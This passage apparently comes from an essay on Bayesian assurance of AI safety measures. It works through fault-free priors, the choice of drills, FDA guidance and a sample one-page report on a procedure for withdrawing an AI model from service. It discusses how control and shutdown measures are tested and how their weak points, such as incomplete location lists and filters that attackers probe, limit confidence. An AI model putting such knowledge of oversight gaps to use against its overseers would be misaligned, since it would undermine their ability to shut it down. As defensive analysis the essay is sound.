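Nobody knows s, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest confidence. With p = 0.92 and k = 5, that value is about 0.7. A faulty system with this value would probably have survived so far, but has only a 17% chance of surviving the next period, which is five times as long. The formula then gives 95% confidence, so a manager who requires that level can rely on the system for about five times as long as it has already operated.

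If the number of vehicles in use is constant, five times the operation takes five times as long. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time. Reaching six times the operation so far takes √6, or 2.45, times the time elapsed, so the supported period is only 1.45 times as long as the record. The table applies this to one year without a failure:

| Prior probability of fault-free | Further operation supported, as a multiple of the past | Time supported, constant use | Time supported, steady growth |
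|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 5 | 5 years | 17 months |
| 0.82 | 1 | 1 year | 5 months |
| 0.72 | 0.5 | 6 months | 2.6 months |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.4 months | 5 weeks |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 2 weeks | 1 week |

Use of an AI service may grow faster than that. If it has long been doubling every three months, total operation reaches six times its present amount after about 2.6 doublings, or eight months, and a longer clean record doesn't extend this period. With an even prior, the supported period stays at about 24 days. A longer record supports a longer period only if the company slows its growth.

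The method assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. It also stops working after one accident. Bishop and colleagues defend this second limitation for early operation, when any accident should cause alarm, but accept that it makes the method inadequate for a large fleet that will have some accidents even if it is acceptably safe.

### Can an AI safety measure be fault-free?

Everything in the table depends on p. Bishop and colleagues think p could plausibly be substantial only for very simple systems, such as a monitor that brakes a factory vehicle when it nears an obstacle, and would not claim this for the learned software that drives a car on public roads. Even expensive conventional software can have serious faults. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy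 the rocket.

A learned misuse filter is a worse candidate than a self-driving car because attackers search for its faults and its developer may update it every day, which restarts its track record. Even after a year with no known failures, some may have gone unnoticed. A value of p near 0.92 would be indefensible for such a filter.

The best candidate is a small, fixed mechanism that engineers can check completely, such as the network switch described earlier, excluding the person who has to press it.

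For everything else, Bishop and colleagues replace zero with a very small bound on the failure probability. The supported period must then be short enough that failures at that bound are negligible. For the withdrawal procedure, the earlier belief gave a 70% chance that X is at most 0.01. Combined with six clean drills, that belief supports the next three orders at 90% confidence, half the number of drills. Twelve clean drills support only the next five orders, a smaller fraction, because even a procedure that fails once in a hundred orders will fail eventually.

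The table is perhaps most useful in reverse, for working back from a planned use to the initial confidence it requires. To be 95% confident that nothing will go wrong while it doubles its total use of a measure, a company needs to have been 82% sure at the outset that the measure was fault-free. If nobody would have committed to that figure then, the clean record does not justify the plan.

### Choosing the next exercise

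An exercise is worth holding for assurance only if one of its possible results would change what the developer does. The developer therefore needs a decision threshold, which should depend on how much loss each kind of error would cause. FDA's guidance allows companies to derive a success criterion by minimising expected loss. If relying on a bad withdrawal procedure would cause nine times as much loss as needlessly delaying over a good one, the developer should rely on the procedure when its confidence that the procedure is good exceeds 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. If the loss would be 99 times as large, the threshold would be 99%.

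With a 5% chance that the list of locations is incomplete, the developer's confidence is 87%, so it should not yet rely on the procedure. Suppose that comparing the list with the cloud partners' bills would reveal 90% of omissions. The options are then:

| Next step | Confidence after a good result | Confidence after a bad result | Could it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One surprise drill | 88% | 48% | No |
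| One announced drill | 87% | Lower | No |
| Three surprise drills, over nine months | About 90% | Lower | Barely |
| Compare the list with the bills, in an afternoon | 91% | The developer corrects the list | Yes |

The most realistic exercise is the wrong choice here, because the drill observer relies on the same list. There is about a 95% chance that the paperwork will show no discrepancy, and that result would change the decision.

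Once the list is confirmed to be correct, a surprise drill becomes the best next step. Another pass would raise confidence to 92%, while a failure would cut it to 51% and reverse the decision. The drill is worth running even though the chance of failure is only about 4%, because relying on a bad procedure would have serious consequences.

In their 2025 study of cyber misuse, Barrett and colleagues propose similarly ranking doubts about a safety case by how much each would lower confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to prove justified, and how much work it would take to resolve. They also recommend bringing in outsiders to look for flaws, because a developer is unlikely to think of every doubt itself.

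### What the drug regulator asks, and what AI frameworks ask

FDA's guidance, published as a draft in January 2026, is not binding. The agency had already approved Rebyota, a treatment to prevent recurrent *C. difficile* infection, in 2022 after a trial whose main analysis used a Bayesian model to borrow data from an earlier study. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that in the draft FDA both permits Bayesian methods and expects companies to justify them in detail.

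Before a trial, the company should specify:

- the size of benefit it must show and the minimum probability of that benefit, with reasons for both;
- the full prior, every source behind it, and every source it left out and why;
- the influence of the prior, and the alternative priors it will try;
- how often the planned trial would lead to a wrong conclusion, under pessimistic assumptions as well as hopeful ones.

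Afterwards it should report whether it met the criterion, how the results change under other priors, how well the model's predictions matched the data, and the code and software versions, so that the FDA can check the work.

The withdrawal developer planned to accept version 8 after three clean drills, but has not yet calculated how often this plan would lead to a wrong conclusion. A procedure that is late on 20% of orders, twice the limit, would pass all three drills 51% of the time. FDA also suggests testing a plan against a more pessimistic prior than the one used in the analysis. If the lateness rates of new versions followed the uniform prior, a quarter of versions would pass three drills, and only 34% of those would be within the limit. Requiring six clean drills would reduce the chance of accepting the 20% procedure to 26%, but a good procedure that is late on 5% of orders would fail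 26% of the time instead of 14%.

Frontier AI developers' frameworks require much less. They commit companies to safeguards when an AI model reaches certain levels of capability, but the Future of Life Institute found that some of those levels are not defined numerically. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines for how a developer should assess confidence. In 2026, Feakins and colleagues found that frontier AI lacked the established regulations and standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements.

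Part of the gap is reasonable, because a drug company can often recruit hundreds of patients to measure one well-defined outcome, while an AI developer may face many kinds of harm with no agreed measure. But a developer could already state the criterion for its withdrawal procedure in advance, disclose the prior and report the result under alternatives, since none of these requires extra data.

### A one-page report

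The developer compares its list with the bills, finds no discrepancy, and completes this report:

| Item | Entry for the withdrawal procedure |
|---|---|
| Claim | For a signed order at a random hour, with no intruder present, the chance that any public access point still serves the AI model after 60 minutes is at most 10% |
| Version and period | Version 8, until the end of 2027 or the next listed change |
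| Decision and threshold | Rely on the procedure as a backup if confidence is at least 90%; wrongly relying on it would cost nine times as much as a needless delay |
| Result | 91% confidence; about a 4% chance that the next order is late |
| Prior | 80% weight on Beta(0.5, 15.5), from the fault tree, a clean credential inspection and six drills of version 7; 20% on Beta(1, 1); recorded before the new drills |
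| New evidence | Three surprise drills started, three passed, none aborted; a different crew each time |
| Range | 82% if the old record has an even chance of applying; 95% if it counts in full |
| Tipping point | Confidence falls below 90% if the chance that the old record applies is under 77% |
| Weakest assumptions | The relevance of the old record; the list of locations, with a 0.5% chance of an omission after the comparison with the bills |
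| Predictions checked | 78% chance of three passes, and all passed; 10 of 12 step times inside their 80% ranges; 35 of 40 past forecasts at 90% came true |
| Risk of wrong approval | A procedure late on 20% of orders would pass three drills 51% of the time |
| Not covered | Hesitation over a real order, since all three drills used a copy of the AI model; forged orders |
| Dissent | The night-shift manager doubts that staff would act without phoning a director |
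| What the result permits | Continued service at the present number of locations; no reduction in other safeguards |
| Next exercise | Surprise drill at a random hour next quarter; a failure would cut confidence to 51% and suspend reliance on the procedure |
| Owner and reviewer | The head of deployment accepts the remaining risk; an outside reviewer holds the data, the code and the dated prior |
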